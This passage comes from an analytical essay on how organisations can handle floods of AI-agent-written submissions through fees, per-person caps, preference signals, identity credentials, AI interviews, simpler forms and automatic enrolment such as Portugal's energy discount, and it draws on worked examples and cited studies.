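Hasan also concludes that a single site always does better by charging agents than by blocking them or doing nothing. That follows largely from assuming that the toll doesn't drive any agents away, because the site has no good substitute, and that a site that blocks agents still gets only the blended price for its human visitors. Take a site with 100 visits, half of them by agents, at the prices above. Doing nothing earns $1.00. A toll of half a cent per agent visit adds 25 cents, before the cost of collecting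 it. Blocking earns 75 cents if half of the people whose agents are blocked visit in person instead. But if the site can prove to advertisers that those 75 visitors are human, it earns $1.50, and blocking becomes the best choice.

Charging only agents makes less sense for a job board or a complaints line. A person has to read each submission whether a human or an agent wrote it, so the charge should be the same. An agent-only fee would also reward users who pass their agents off as people, and it would burden those who rely on an agent because of a disability.

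Repeated checks of a booking page are a better target for a charge. At a tenth of a cent per check, a person who checks 20 times pays 2 cents, while an agent that checks every second for eight hours pays $28.80. The site can charge everyone, so it doesn't have to work out who is human. If it allocated bookings by lottery, nobody would have a reason to keep checking.

### When people can't afford the charge

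The calculation behind the $16.86 fee assumed that every applicant valued the job equally and could pay. A job seeker who needs 60 applications to find work would pay about $1,012 while she has no wages. If employers interview one applicant in ten but only one in 20 of those with a foreign name, an interview costs $169 in fees for the first group and $337 for the second. The applicants whom employers reject most often therefore pay the most. The calculation also can't distinguish an applicant who gives up because she has run out of money from one who didn't want the job enough to pay.

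Defenders of fees can answer that friction was unfair too, because it favoured people who wrote easily and had time to spare. In the job example, the fee and the agent together cost $17.86 per application, less than the $20 applying used to cost. But much of that $20 was the value of the applicant's time, and an unemployed person may have time but not cash.

Bhattacharya and Makiranta's Cambridge study suggests that a charge can also hurt people who never pay it. The simulated rent rise was £100 a week at King's and Trinity, two of the most popular colleges. It left the median man £98.27 a week worse off and the median woman £27.59 better off. At least three-quarters of men lost and at least three-quarters of women gained. Only about 16% of the men who applied for economics in 2013 had applied to either college. Most of the other men could lose only because applicants who avoided King's and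 Trinity crowded into the colleges they had chosen.

Bhattacharya and Makiranta can't trace the difference to a single cause. Women responded more strongly to rent, so the same disappointment equals a smaller loss in pounds for them, but that can't explain why most of them gained. They deliberately chose a large increase, and assumed that applicants know their chances and that colleges don't add places. The study compared men with women, not rich applicants with poor ones, so it isn't direct evidence that charges hurt poorer people, but it is a reason to simulate or test a charge on different groups before adopting it, even if everyone faces the same price.

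#### Giving the money back

A refund can remove the deterrent if people get more back for applying more. In the job example, 56 applicants pay $944 in total. If the employer gives each of them $16.86 back, applying is free again. A job board could instead share the money equally among all registered job seekers, however often they applied. With 1,000 job seekers and 1,000 such jobs, each person would pay $944 on average and get $944 back. Somebody who sent 20 applications would gain $607, and somebody who sent 100 would lose $742.

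Sharing the revenue protects people who apply rarely, but those who struggle to find work still lose, and they have to pay before they receive their share. Sharing would not have rescued the median man at Cambridge either. The simulation left out what happened to the extra rent, but if one student in ten paid the £100 and the university divided it equally, each student would get back £10 a week.

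A public body that charges for complaints and appeals could refund the fee to anyone who wins. With a $20 fee, somebody with an 80% chance of success pays $4 on average, and somebody with a 5% chance pays $19. The refund works only if people can judge their chances, and a person with a sound claim but no lawyer may not know it is sound. The office that decides the complaint should not keep the fees of those who lose.

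#### Waivers

Waiving the fee for people on low incomes helps those who lack the cash to pay it, but it also makes submissions free again for part of the population. Suppose 300 of 1,000 job seekers qualify and their agents send 200 applications each, while the other 700 pay and send ten each. The 300 then account for about 90% of all applications. A waiver therefore needs a limit on how many submissions it covers.

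Proving a low income also takes paperwork, which can deter the people the waiver is meant to help. A job board could avoid most of that paperwork by accepting an existing benefit record as proof.

#### Equal free allowances

Giving everyone the same number of free submissions avoids the need for an income test. If a job board allows 20 free applications a month and charges $16.86 for each one after that, nobody has to pay to start looking for work, while someone who sends 200 in a month pays about $3,035. The allowance needs to be large enough for an ordinary search. The board can estimate that number from how many applications successful job seekers sent before agents arrived.

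People with money can still buy extra chances, some of which are taken from applicants who stay within the allowance. The board can reduce that advantage by raising the price of extra applications, or remove it by not selling any. It also has to stop people from borrowing or buying other people's allowances, because an applicant facing a $3,035 bill has good reason to ask nine friends for theirs.

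## Limiting submissions per person

A cap limits how many submissions one person may make in a period. An agent can write an application for almost nothing, but under a cap of ten, each one a person sends uses up a chance to apply somewhere else. Everyone gets the same number, whatever their income, and nobody can buy more.

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, 500 employers have one job each, and every person's agent sends 200 applications. The average job gets 400 applications. A cap of ten per person reduces that to 20, so an employer who spends five minutes on each application reads for less than two hours instead of more than 33. Each application also becomes more informative, as in Weinberg and Zou's college example. When an applicant sends 200 applications, each one shows only that the job is among their top 40%, but when they can send only ten, it shows that the job is in their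 top 2%.

Popular employers could still get far more than 20 applications. *Application Flows* (Davis and Samaniego de la Parra, 2024) found that applications were distributed much too unevenly to reflect random search, and that almost half went to openings posted in the past 48 hours. If half of the 10,000 applications went to 50 popular jobs, those employers would get 100 each and the other 450 about 11 each. Agents built on the same model might make this worse by recommending the same ten jobs to similar people.

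Fradkin and colleagues found that telling people which jobs are crowded steers some of them elsewhere, but the effect is small. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports that this information raised applications to jobs with few or no applicants by 0.9% to 6.4%. Under a cap, anyone who had used up their allowance could only move an application from one job to another.

### When people can't tell where they stand a chance

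A cap most harms people who can't tell which jobs suit them. Suppose a job seeker is suitable for one job in 20 and the adverts don't show which. With ten applications she has a 40% chance of reaching at least one suitable job, and with 200 she is almost certain to.

People whom employers often reject also lose more under a limit. In the earlier fee example, one in ten applications led to an interview for most applicants, but only one in 20 for those with a foreign name. At those rates, ten applications give the first group a 65% chance of at least one interview and the second group a 40% chance. Under a fee, people in the second group who had the money could at least pay for more attempts.

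A cap can also harm employers. If one applicant in 20 is suitable, an employer with 400 applicants can expect about 20 suitable ones, while an employer with 20 applicants has a 36% chance of getting none. But an employer that reads only 20 of the 400 applications, chosen at random, runs the same 36% risk, so the cap harms only employers that would have read more than 20.

In *Labor Market Tightness and Hiring Outcomes*, Ziegler (2026) found that Austrian employers with more applicants filled jobs faster and hired people who stayed longer. Ziegler isolated the effect by using increases in applicants that followed mass layoffs. The finding is therefore about the number of people applying, not the number of applications each person sends, which is what a cap limits.

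### How tight a cap should be

The main theory of application limits comes from *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021). In its model, applicants decide how many applications to send, and each one reduces their payoff. Every applicant has the same chance of suiting any job, and neither side knows in advance who suits whom. Each employer reads applications one at a time and makes an offer to each suitable person until somebody accepts. Applicants take the first offer they get, and employers can't see who has already found a job.

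If a person sends m applications, each costs c, and each has a chance p of producing an offer, her expected gain is

1 − e^(−mp) − c·m

where getting a job is worth 1. She treats p as fixed when she chooses m, but p falls when everyone sends more.

Suppose a match is worth $1,000 to the job seeker and $1,000 to the employer, an application costs $1.73 to send, and reading one costs $2. With two people for every job, the model predicts that each person will send 200 applications if there is no cap. Solving the equations for different caps gives these results:

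| Jobs that suit each person | Cap | Jobs filled | Average gain per job seeker | Average gain per employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 100% | $153 | $994 |
| Half | 10 | 99.9% | $482 | $994 |
| One in 20 | None | 100% | $153 | $945 |
| One in 20 | 40 | 95% | $405 | $896 |
| One in 20 | 10 | 57% | $269 | $545 |

Without a cap, job seekers spend about $347 each on applications, and half still end up without a job. As in the single-job example, cheaper applications wouldn't reduce that spending, because people would send more, at least until everyone was applying to all 500 jobs.

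A cap of ten applications per person works very well when half of the jobs suit each person, but it leaves 43% of the jobs empty when only one in 20 does. In the second case, the combined gain for two job seekers and one employer per job is about $1,251 without a cap, $1,083 with a cap of ten, and $1,705 with a cap of 40. An operator therefore needs to know how often applicants are suitable before choosing a cap.

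Better recommendations would allow a tighter cap. Arnosti and colleagues point out that an applicant's chance of suiting a job can depend on how well the platform helps people search. If an agent could raise the share of its owner's applications that are suitable from one in 20 to one in two, the owner would lose very little under a cap of ten.

The cap barely affects employers in the first two rows because they stop reading after about three applications. In the model, all suitable applicants are equally good, so employers have no reason to compare them. An employer that wants the best candidate would save more reading time under a cap but have fewer people to choose from.

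#### When jobs outnumber applicants

Applications that are easy to send hurt employers most when there are more jobs than applicants. Each applicant may attract several offers, so many employers spend time on people who have already taken another job. If applicants get three offers on average, about 32% of offers reach someone who is still available. Some employers give up, and the rest gain nothing on average because the effort of reading applications cancels out the value of the hire.

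Arnosti and colleagues prove that this happens whenever jobs outnumber applicants and applying becomes easy enough, however little effort it takes to read an application. Under those conditions, some cap on applications makes both applicants and employers better off. They also cite evidence from Airbnb that approaching unavailable people does damage: only 15% of enquiries led to a booking, and a first rejection halved the chance that a guest would book anything.

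For employers, a fee works as well as a cap if it reduces applications to the same number. Applicants do worse under the fee unless they get the money back. Applicants and employers may do best under different caps, but in the cases Arnosti and colleagues calculated, a single cap could give each side at least three-quarters of what it would get from its own preferred cap.

The effects of a cap are less predictable when applicants differ in skill. Sometimes it limits only the less skilled, which helps everyone else. In other cases it limits only the more skilled, and the reduced competition attracts weaker applicants who had stayed away.

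### Limiting applicants per job

A platform can also limit how many applications each job receives. Horton and Vasserman tested this on about 46,000 adverts over four months in an online market for remote work. Half of the adverts, chosen at random, closed to new applicants after 50 active applications or five days, whichever came first. Employers could reopen an advert by pressing a button, but only about 7% did.

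The limit of 50 affected few jobs, but those jobs mattered a lot to applicants, since roughly 10% of jobs attracted 40% of applications. In the latest version of the study, Horton and colleagues report that the intervention cut the number of applicants by 11%, with no discernible effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. In an earlier analysis, Horton and Vasserman also found no discernible change in wages or hours worked. When they compared applications by the same worker, they found that the chance of winning a job was about 17% higher if the advert had a limit.

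That 17% may overstate what workers would gain if every advert had a limit. People who found an advert closed could apply to one without a limit, which would reduce success rates there and widen the gap. If applications fell by 11% across the whole market and hires stayed the same, the average success rate would rise by about 12%.

With a limit per job, an employer never has to read more than 50 applications, but the limit favours whoever applies first. In the experiment, applications most commonly arrived about half an hour after the advert appeared. Agents could fill all 50 places within a minute. The platform could avoid a race by keeping the advert open for a day and drawing 50 applications at random.

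### Why a cap per person may not limit the total

Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from any lead investigator, not counting applications for training and conference grants. NIH (2025) justified the cap with evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

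The number of applications has still reached a record. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports 33,640 for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, before the small-business deadlines. Most review panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications, instead of about half.

The cap affects few people, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). If 13 out of 1,000 researchers send ten applications each and the other 987 send one, a cap of six cuts the total from 1,117 to 1,065, or by 5%. If AI then leads half of the 987 to send a second application, the total rises to about 1,559 without anyone breaking the rule. The NIH total might have been higher without the cap, so the record doesn't show that the cap had no effect.

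Researchers can also divide the lead role among themselves. An application counts only towards the limits of its lead investigators, as Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains, so a laboratory with three senior researchers can submit 18 a year if each leads six. UC Davis' *NIH will accept up to 6 submissions per year per PI* advises people near the limit to think carefully about whom they list as lead. An application with three leads counts towards all three limits, which discourages researchers from leading jointly. When NIH proposed a separate cap on how many grants one person could hold, commenters warned that people might shift formal roles to get round it, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026).

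An annual cap doesn't prevent a rush in any one round. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* shows that the 2027 allowance of six applications covers deadlines from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027, so someone could use all six at the first deadline.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five papers for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list of submissions showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, up from about 800 at each of the previous two editions. Under the limit, as few as 333 people could have submitted them all if each wrote five papers alone.

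STOC also publishes submissions with their authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. These rules may deter people from submitting papers they don't understand, even if the cap doesn't. But we can't judge from the figure of 1,665 how well the cap or the other rules work, because AI has also helped people produce many more results worth submitting.

A cap cuts the total more when a few people send most of the submissions. In the earlier example of one heavy user among twenty applicants, a cap of 20 applications per person reduces the total from 390 to 210. An operator can estimate the reduction from its own records by adding up each person's submissions beyond the proposed cap. This sum is the most that the cap would have removed if nobody had otherwise changed their behaviour.

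Caps suit complaints less well than job applications. A job seeker's eleventh application usually serves the same goal as the first ten, getting a job, but a tenant's eleventh complaint may be about a different fault. A complaints office that needs a cap could let people exceed it after a short review.

### Preference signals

A preference signal system lets people apply as widely as they like but gives each person only a few signals to attach to the applications they care about most. If the 1,000 job seekers in the earlier example have two signals each, the average employer receives four signalled applications among its 400 and can read those first. Using an agent to write more applications, or more enthusiastic ones, doesn't give a person more signals.

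In a hiring market run by the American Economic Association, new economics PhDs can each send up to two signals to employers. The signals contain no message and are valuable because they are scarce.

Theoretical support for signals is mixed. Arnosti and colleagues cite two models in which signals produce more matches because people accept more of the offers they get, and one by Kushnir (2013) in which signals can reduce matches. Signals may also go to only a few recipients. If all 1,000 job seekers signal only the 50 most popular employers, those employers get 40 signals each and the other 450 get none.

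American medical residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, provides better evidence about interviews. In the 2020–21 season, applicants in ear, nose and throat surgery could signal up to five programmes. Pletcher and colleagues (2022) surveyed them and found that they got interviews at 58% of the programmes they signalled and 14% of the others. Part of that gap exists because applicants signal programmes where they already have a good chance. But the rate was 23% at a comparison programme they had not signalled, so the signal itself probably made a considerable difference.

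That doesn't mean signals increased the total number of interviews. If programmes interview as many people as before, an extra interview for one applicant means one fewer for the others, and the benefit comes from interviewing people who are more likely to accept.

Applicants with only a few signals also have little reason to apply less widely, because an application without a signal still has some chance. A larger number of signals works more like a cap. If programmes seldom interview anyone who hasn't signalled them, an application without a signal is hardly worth sending. Orthopaedic surgery gave applicants 30 signals in 2022–23, and they began sending fewer applications.

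Ordinary employers have begun to use signals as well. Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, lets people mark one application a month as being for their dream job. An employer might mistake the mark for desperation, and people who misjudge their chances may waste it on a job they can't get.

*A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets* (2026) proposes a standard questionnaire about candidates' preferences instead of a few signals. Departments could learn much more from it about what a candidate wants. But if an agent can give each department different flattering answers, the questionnaire would have the same weakness as a tailored letter. Requiring candidates to send the same answers to every department would make it harder to exploit.

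The forum post *resume limiting* proposes that a government issue codes certifying where an application falls in a person's count for the month, such as fourth. People could still send more than ten, but an employer could choose to read only applications numbered one to ten. The codes would work across job boards, whereas a cap set by one board lets people start again on another.

### Counting people instead of accounts

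All these limits depend on knowing which submissions come from the same person. How much checking a channel needs depends on what the sender hopes to gain. A researcher can't collect a grant under an invented name, so NIH can count applications through the accounts that investigators already use. A stranger sending a sales message doesn't need a real name, so limiting those messages per person requires more checking.

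#### Accounts

Counting submissions by account is the simplest method, and nearly every platform can do it. It stops people from exceeding the limit by accident and deters those who don't want the trouble of opening another account. But an agent can open extra accounts for them, and people can use those to evade a cap just as they can to evade a rising fee.

Opening an ordinary account may require giving only an email address, which excludes few people who are already online. Requiring a phone number makes duplicate accounts more expensive but excludes people who share a phone. A job board can also compare names, phone numbers and work histories across accounts, although it may mistake two people with similar details for one.

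#### Verified identity

A platform can ask for a passport and a live photograph, or accept a login from a government identity system. Either method stops most people from opening several accounts in their own name. It doesn't stop them from using a friend's allowance, and someone with forged or stolen documents may still pass the check.

The platform gets the person's legal name and often their date of birth and face. It can then connect everything the person does there, and a data breach could expose all of it. This loss of privacy matters less for a job application, which already contains a name, than for a complaint from someone who fears retaliation.

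Identity checks exclude people without current documents, including some migrants and homeless people. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. People whose documents show an old name or photograph may also have trouble.

Banks routinely check identity, and India's national identity system covers more than a billion people. LinkedIn offers identity checks, though most members can use the site without one. EU law requires member states to provide a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make verification much cheaper, which could make caps per person practical for smaller channels.

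#### Proof of one unique person

To enforce a cap, a platform needs to know whether it has counted someone before, but it doesn't need their name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets a platform check this while revealing little else about the person. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and the person appears under a different pseudonym on every service. A job board could count someone's applications without being able to link their account to the ones they use elsewhere.

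Separate pseudonyms would let her send ten applications on each of several boards. Cryptography offers a way to share one limit among them. Her phone holds a secret number that the issuer has approved, and it produces a token for each application:

token = f(secret, month, application number)

The function f scrambles its inputs so that nobody can recover the secret from its output. Her phone also proves, without revealing the secret, that the issuer approved the secret and that the application number is between one and ten. The boards keep a common list of used tokens and reject repeats. She can't make a valid eleventh token, and nobody can tell from two tokens that they came from the same person. The codes in *resume limiting* could use a similar method, with the application number left visible.

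These credentials would stop one person from posing as twenty if the issuer enrols each person only once. They wouldn't stop people from selling or lending their credentials. If three issuers don't compare records, a person could get a credential from each and send 30 applications. A single issuer would solve that problem but give one organisation the power to exclude people everywhere.

Enrolment may reveal more about a person than everyday use does, because the issuer has to check that the person has not enrolled before. World, a private project that scans people's irises to make this check, had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025, a tiny share of internet users. Authorities in Spain and Kenya have ordered it to stop scanning at various times. Issuers that rely on documents avoid iris scans but exclude the same people as other document checks do.

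#### Credentials for agents

An agent's credential can show whom the agent is acting for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes how to extend existing login standards to do this. The user signs a permission that states which agent it covers, what that agent may do and when the permission expires. A job board checks the permission and counts each application toward the user's limit of ten, so she can't send 50 by using five agents.

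The credential also lets a user withdraw permission from an agent that misbehaves, and it helps the board find the responsible person. But it can't stop an agent from posing as its owner in an ordinary browser, so the board still has to count the user's own submissions.

With this credential, the platform learns which agent a person uses and perhaps what she has allowed it to do. Platforms might not recognise agents that people run themselves or get from small companies.

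Such credentials are still in the early stages of use. Some agents, including OpenAI's, can sign their requests to show websites which company operates them. This helps sites block impostors, but it doesn't help them enforce a cap per person, because a signature from OpenAI doesn't show which user sent the request. Visa and Mastercard have announced systems that connect a shopping agent to a cardholder, which is closer to what a cap requires.

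### Using identity checks against rival agents

A platform that can identify agents can also block those that compete with it. In November 2025, Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent should have the same permissions as the person using it, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income.

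A website needs some way to trace an agent that makes thousands of requests or leaks customers' details. But agents have a reason to hide if identifying themselves could get them blocked, which makes them harder to count accurately. Agents are more likely to identify themselves to a platform if doing so doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

A cap helps test a platform's motives for refusing a competitor's agent, because enforcing the cap requires only the user's identity and a count of her submissions. If a verified user has sent three of her ten allowed applications, the fourth takes the same effort to read whichever company made her agent. Refusing it because a competitor made the agent doesn't reduce congestion any further than the cap already does. The platform might still have a security reason to refuse, but it should be able to state that reason and apply the same standard to its own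 agent.

A regulator could run this test with matched accounts. Half would use the platform's own agent and half a rival's, all with valid credentials and identical requests. The regulator would compare how many requests succeed, how long they take and how often users have to pass another identity check. It should also check whether submissions through the platform's own agent count towards the cap, because exempting them would help the platform sell its agent.

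## Handling more submissions instead of deterring them

Fees and caps make sense if some submissions shouldn't be sent. But suppose a benefits office wrongly cuts 1,000 people's payments and agents help them all object. A fee that halves the number of objections leaves 500 people without money they are owed. Adding capacity is better here, provided correcting a mistake is worth more than it costs.

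Adding capacity may also be the only lawful option. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, and that the law requires some services to respond to the submissions they receive. Friction also tends to keep out poorer people and those who struggle with computers, who may need these services most.

The main drawback is that new registers and data standards can take years, while an office can sometimes introduce a fee or block internet addresses within days. Schmitz and colleagues think governments may fall back on friction because nothing else is quick enough once a surge has begun. An office that wants to avoid this has to start work on registers and standards early.

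### Interviews run by AI

An employer that can't learn much from letters could interview nearly everybody instead. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Of the 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 of these to a phone interview with an AI, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and the rest to a choice between the two.

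The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and applicants then took a half-hour test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
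|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Were still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The extra people hired don't seem to have been worse. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that productivity did not fall. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian says the gain in retention lasted for up to four months.

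The AI may have done better because it was more thorough. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews, which more often ended early because the applicant failed a requirement. But the AI broke down in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to it. The firm supplied the data, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study.

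#### The queue moved to the reviewers

AI interviews happened sooner but did not speed up hiring. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days with the AI and 2.58 days with a recruiter. Recruiters already knew the applicants they had interviewed, while the AI's interviews had to wait for somebody to review them. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without, although that difference could be due to chance.

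The savings also depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. With a set-up cost of $10,000, the AI pays for itself after 8,475 interviews at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest. Where a human interview costs $6.37, it pays for itself within 3,000 interviews at any of these AI prices. These rough estimates don't include any extra time recruiters spend reviewing.

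Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it could call them straight away. Those who did had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter. People with more options may react differently. Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, reports that people who already have jobs are avoiding these companies.

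#### Whether interviews replace the lost information

The experiment compared AI interviewers with human ones, so it can't show whether employers learn as much from an interview as they once did from a tailored letter. When the AI conducted the interview, recruiters also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test.

*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to answering the question. It reports a randomised trial of 36,862 applicants in which the pass rate in the final round was 20 percentage points higher with AI interviews than with résumé screening. That suggests an interview can reveal things that a résumé doesn't, but the trial didn't test whether it reveals more than a tailored letter.

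Interviews also restore some of the effort that agents removed. An interview and a test like those in the Philippines take 40 to 50 minutes, so someone who applied for 200 such jobs would need at least 133 hours. If that time is worth $15 per application, the number of applicants under open entry in the earlier job example falls from 1,000 to about 62, close to the best number. Applicants still spend about $1,000 between them, as with the tedious form, but the employer learns something from their effort. Both benefits would shrink if applicants read out answers from a language model or sent their own voice agents.

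### Software that reads and sorts

Even a fairly accurate filter can leave a lot to read. In the earlier example with unequal applicants, 50 of the 1,000 were suited to the job. Suppose software passes 90% of the suited applicants and 10% of the others. The employer then has 140 applications to read, 45 of them from suited people, and never sees the other five suited applicants. If agents double the number of unsuited applicants, the same software passes 235 applications. The filter cuts the reading by more than four-fifths in both cases, but the amount left to read still grows with the number of unsuited applicants.

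The five rejected applicants are worse off if every employer uses the same filter. *Filtering the labor pool* describes a field experiment in a large online labour market, where employers with access to filters interviewed 3.4% fewer applicants. The filters removed stronger candidates as well as weaker ones. The study also argues that firms filtering for the same signals will pursue the same people, who can then ask for more money and turn down more offers.

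Pass rates can hide errors in selection. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared a single AI judgment of each résumé with an exchange between an applicant's agent and an employer's agent. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications but not the same ones. Some selections also changed when the researchers reran the same method, so an applicant could be rejected by chance. The résumés were artificial, so the study can't show which method chose better people.

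In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that software could safely make the final hiring decision. The law often prevents public bodies from letting it do so anyway. Schmitz and colleagues note that many countries restrict automated government decisions, and EU data protection law, with some exceptions, protects people from decisions that seriously affect them and are made solely by software.

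Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't help much if that person approves 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Where the law allows it, an office could let software grant clear-cut claims and send every possible refusal to staff. Staff would then focus on the cases where a mistake hurts the applicant most, although the office would still need to check a sample of the approvals for fraud.

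#### Performing for the filter

People change what they submit when they know software will judge it. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes University of Georgia research on recorded video interviews, in which applicants answer set questions. Applicants exaggerated considerably more when they expected an AI to score them. The AI scored applicants who exaggerated as highly as honest ones with the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down.

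When the researchers told applicants what the AI would look for, including keywords and facial expressions, exaggeration fell to the level seen with human reviewers. This is encouraging because many employers keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming. But an agent given the keywords can put them into every written application. Publishing the criteria is safer when they concern facts the employer can check, such as a licence or a work record.

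### Asking people for less

An office can also redesign a service so that each submission takes less work. Some filings in the German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Reading 4,000 pages at one minute a page takes nearly 67 hours. A form could ask which decision the person disputes, what is wrong with it and why the matter can't wait, with a limit of perhaps 500 words. It doesn't matter whether an agent fills it in. The court would have to let people with complicated cases ask for more space.

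Separate fields also make a submission easier to check. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organisation TNO, mentions a case in which a municipality and a court spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that did not exist. If every reference has its own field, software can look it up before a judge reads the filing. South Korea has introduced a service that verifies case numbers.

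Some requirements can be dropped. In an example by Qian and Yu, a burdensome test admits the same people as a ranking by credentials would.

#### Portugal's automatic energy discount

The most thorough redesign removes the application. Portugal introduced a discount on energy bills for poorer households in 2010, but they had to apply for it and submit several documents to prove they qualified. Many had never heard of it or gave up on the paperwork. The Portugal News reported that 110,000 households received it in 2015.

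Since 1 July 2016, the state has found eligible households itself. According to *Energy Consumer Protection Policies*, by the government's energy directorate (DGEG), energy companies send customer data to the directorate, which draws up the list of beneficiaries. The eligibility check combines tax and social security records. Under the new rules, households receive notice that they will get the discount and have 30 days to refuse it, according to The Portugal News.

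The number of families with the discount rose by roughly 400%, according to EIPA's *ASET*. Starting from 110,000, that would be about 550,000, well short of the government's aim of around one million. Automation may not explain the whole increase, since 31,738 households joined in the first three months of 2016, before the change. But if the 440,000 additional families had applied on paper and each form had taken staff 20 minutes, processing them would have taken almost 147,000 hours. Agents can't flood this channel with applications, because nobody needs to submit one.

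Many other Portuguese benefits still require manual applications. OECD's *The social benefit architecture in Portugal* found that some have fewer than 1,000 recipients and probably cost a lot per recipient to administer. Policy in Practice's *The art of the possible* (2025) proposes automatically enrolling eligible British households in a water bill discount and using a single "Apply Once" form for support that still needs an application.

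Automatic payment works when existing records show who qualifies. It suits a discount based on income much better than a disability benefit that depends on how well somebody can walk or cook. Records can also be out of date, so people the system misses still need a way to apply.

The Portuguese state and energy suppliers also pay about five times as much in discounts when five times as many families receive them. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's welfare department bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. A government that budgets this way could process every claim and still run out of money to pay them.

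### Answering before people ask

Some people send submissions only because they can't find the information they need. Most submissions to Berlin's data protection authority, for example, were requests for advice. Clear published answers could settle many routine questions, and agents make those answers more useful because an agent can find the relevant page for someone who would never have looked. An authority that answers information requests can also publish the documents it releases, so that the next person doesn't have to ask.

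A status page lets people check the progress of their case without asking staff. Schmitz and colleagues list checking for updates and chasing officials among the chores that agents can take over. Suppose an office has 1,000 open cases and every sender's agent asks about progress once a week. At two minutes a reply, answering them takes 33 hours, nearly one person's working week. If the backlog doubles, so do the enquiries, which leaves staff less time to work on the cases.

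A status page needs to show what the office is waiting for and when the sender can expect a decision, in a form that an agent can read without contacting staff. If it shows only "in progress", the enquiries will continue. The office also has to keep its pages correct, because agents will repeat an outdated rule to everyone who asks.

There is little evidence on how many submissions published answers or status pages prevent once people use agents. An office could estimate the possible reduction by reading a few hundred recent messages and counting those that either one would have made unnecessary.

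### Whether capacity invites more submissions

The main objection to adding capacity is that more submissions will arrive to fill it. Road planners call this induced demand. A wider road can attract more drivers until it is as slow as before. How far this applies to a shared channel depends on what senders gain from the extra capacity.

In the example with a single job, cheaper reading attracts nobody, because it changes neither the value of the job nor the $1 it costs to apply. Suppose software reads as well as a person:

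| Cost of reading one application | Applicants under open entry | Best number of applicants | Welfare under open entry | Best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 1,000 | 56 | $7,990 | $10,657 |
| $0.10 | 1,000 | 94 | $9,890 | $10,791 |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 99 | $9,990 | $10,801 |

Cheaper reading raises the best number of applicants because each one costs less to consider. When reading is free, the loss from having no rule falls from $2,667 to $811. But there are still about ten times too many applicants, and the remaining loss comes from their own wasted effort. A fee would still help, although the right amount falls from about $16.86 to $9.10.

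A service line is different because faster replies can encourage more people to contact it. In the earlier queueing example, an office that could finish 100 cases a day received 95, and each took 0.2 days on average. If the office raises its capacity to 120 and arrivals stay the same, the average falls to 0.04 days. But if the shorter wait attracts people who had been put off, arrivals could rise to 115 a day, which would bring the average back to 0.2 days.

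The office now handles 20 more cases a day, though a manager who looks only at waiting times would call the extra capacity a failure. Whether it was worth paying for depends on how many of the new claims are sound.

The experiment in the Philippines can't show whether AI interviews attract more applicants, because the firm assigned the interviewer after people had applied. An office can learn more by expanding some branches before others and comparing how many new cases each branch receives and how many of those cases succeed.

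### When capacity needs a limit or a charge

Capacity alone can be enough when each person has only one thing to claim and everyone who qualifies can have it, as with Portugal's discount or a tax refund. The organisation also needs enough money to pay valid claims and enough staff for any step that the law reserves for people. If it has both, a rise in submissions eventually levels off because the number of eligible people is limited.

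Channels that people can use repeatedly need a limit as well. One person with an agent could send 1,000 information requests in a day, and answering them at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours. A cap of, say, 20 a month would prevent that and rarely affect ordinary users. Journalists and others with good reason to send more would need a way to apply for an exception.

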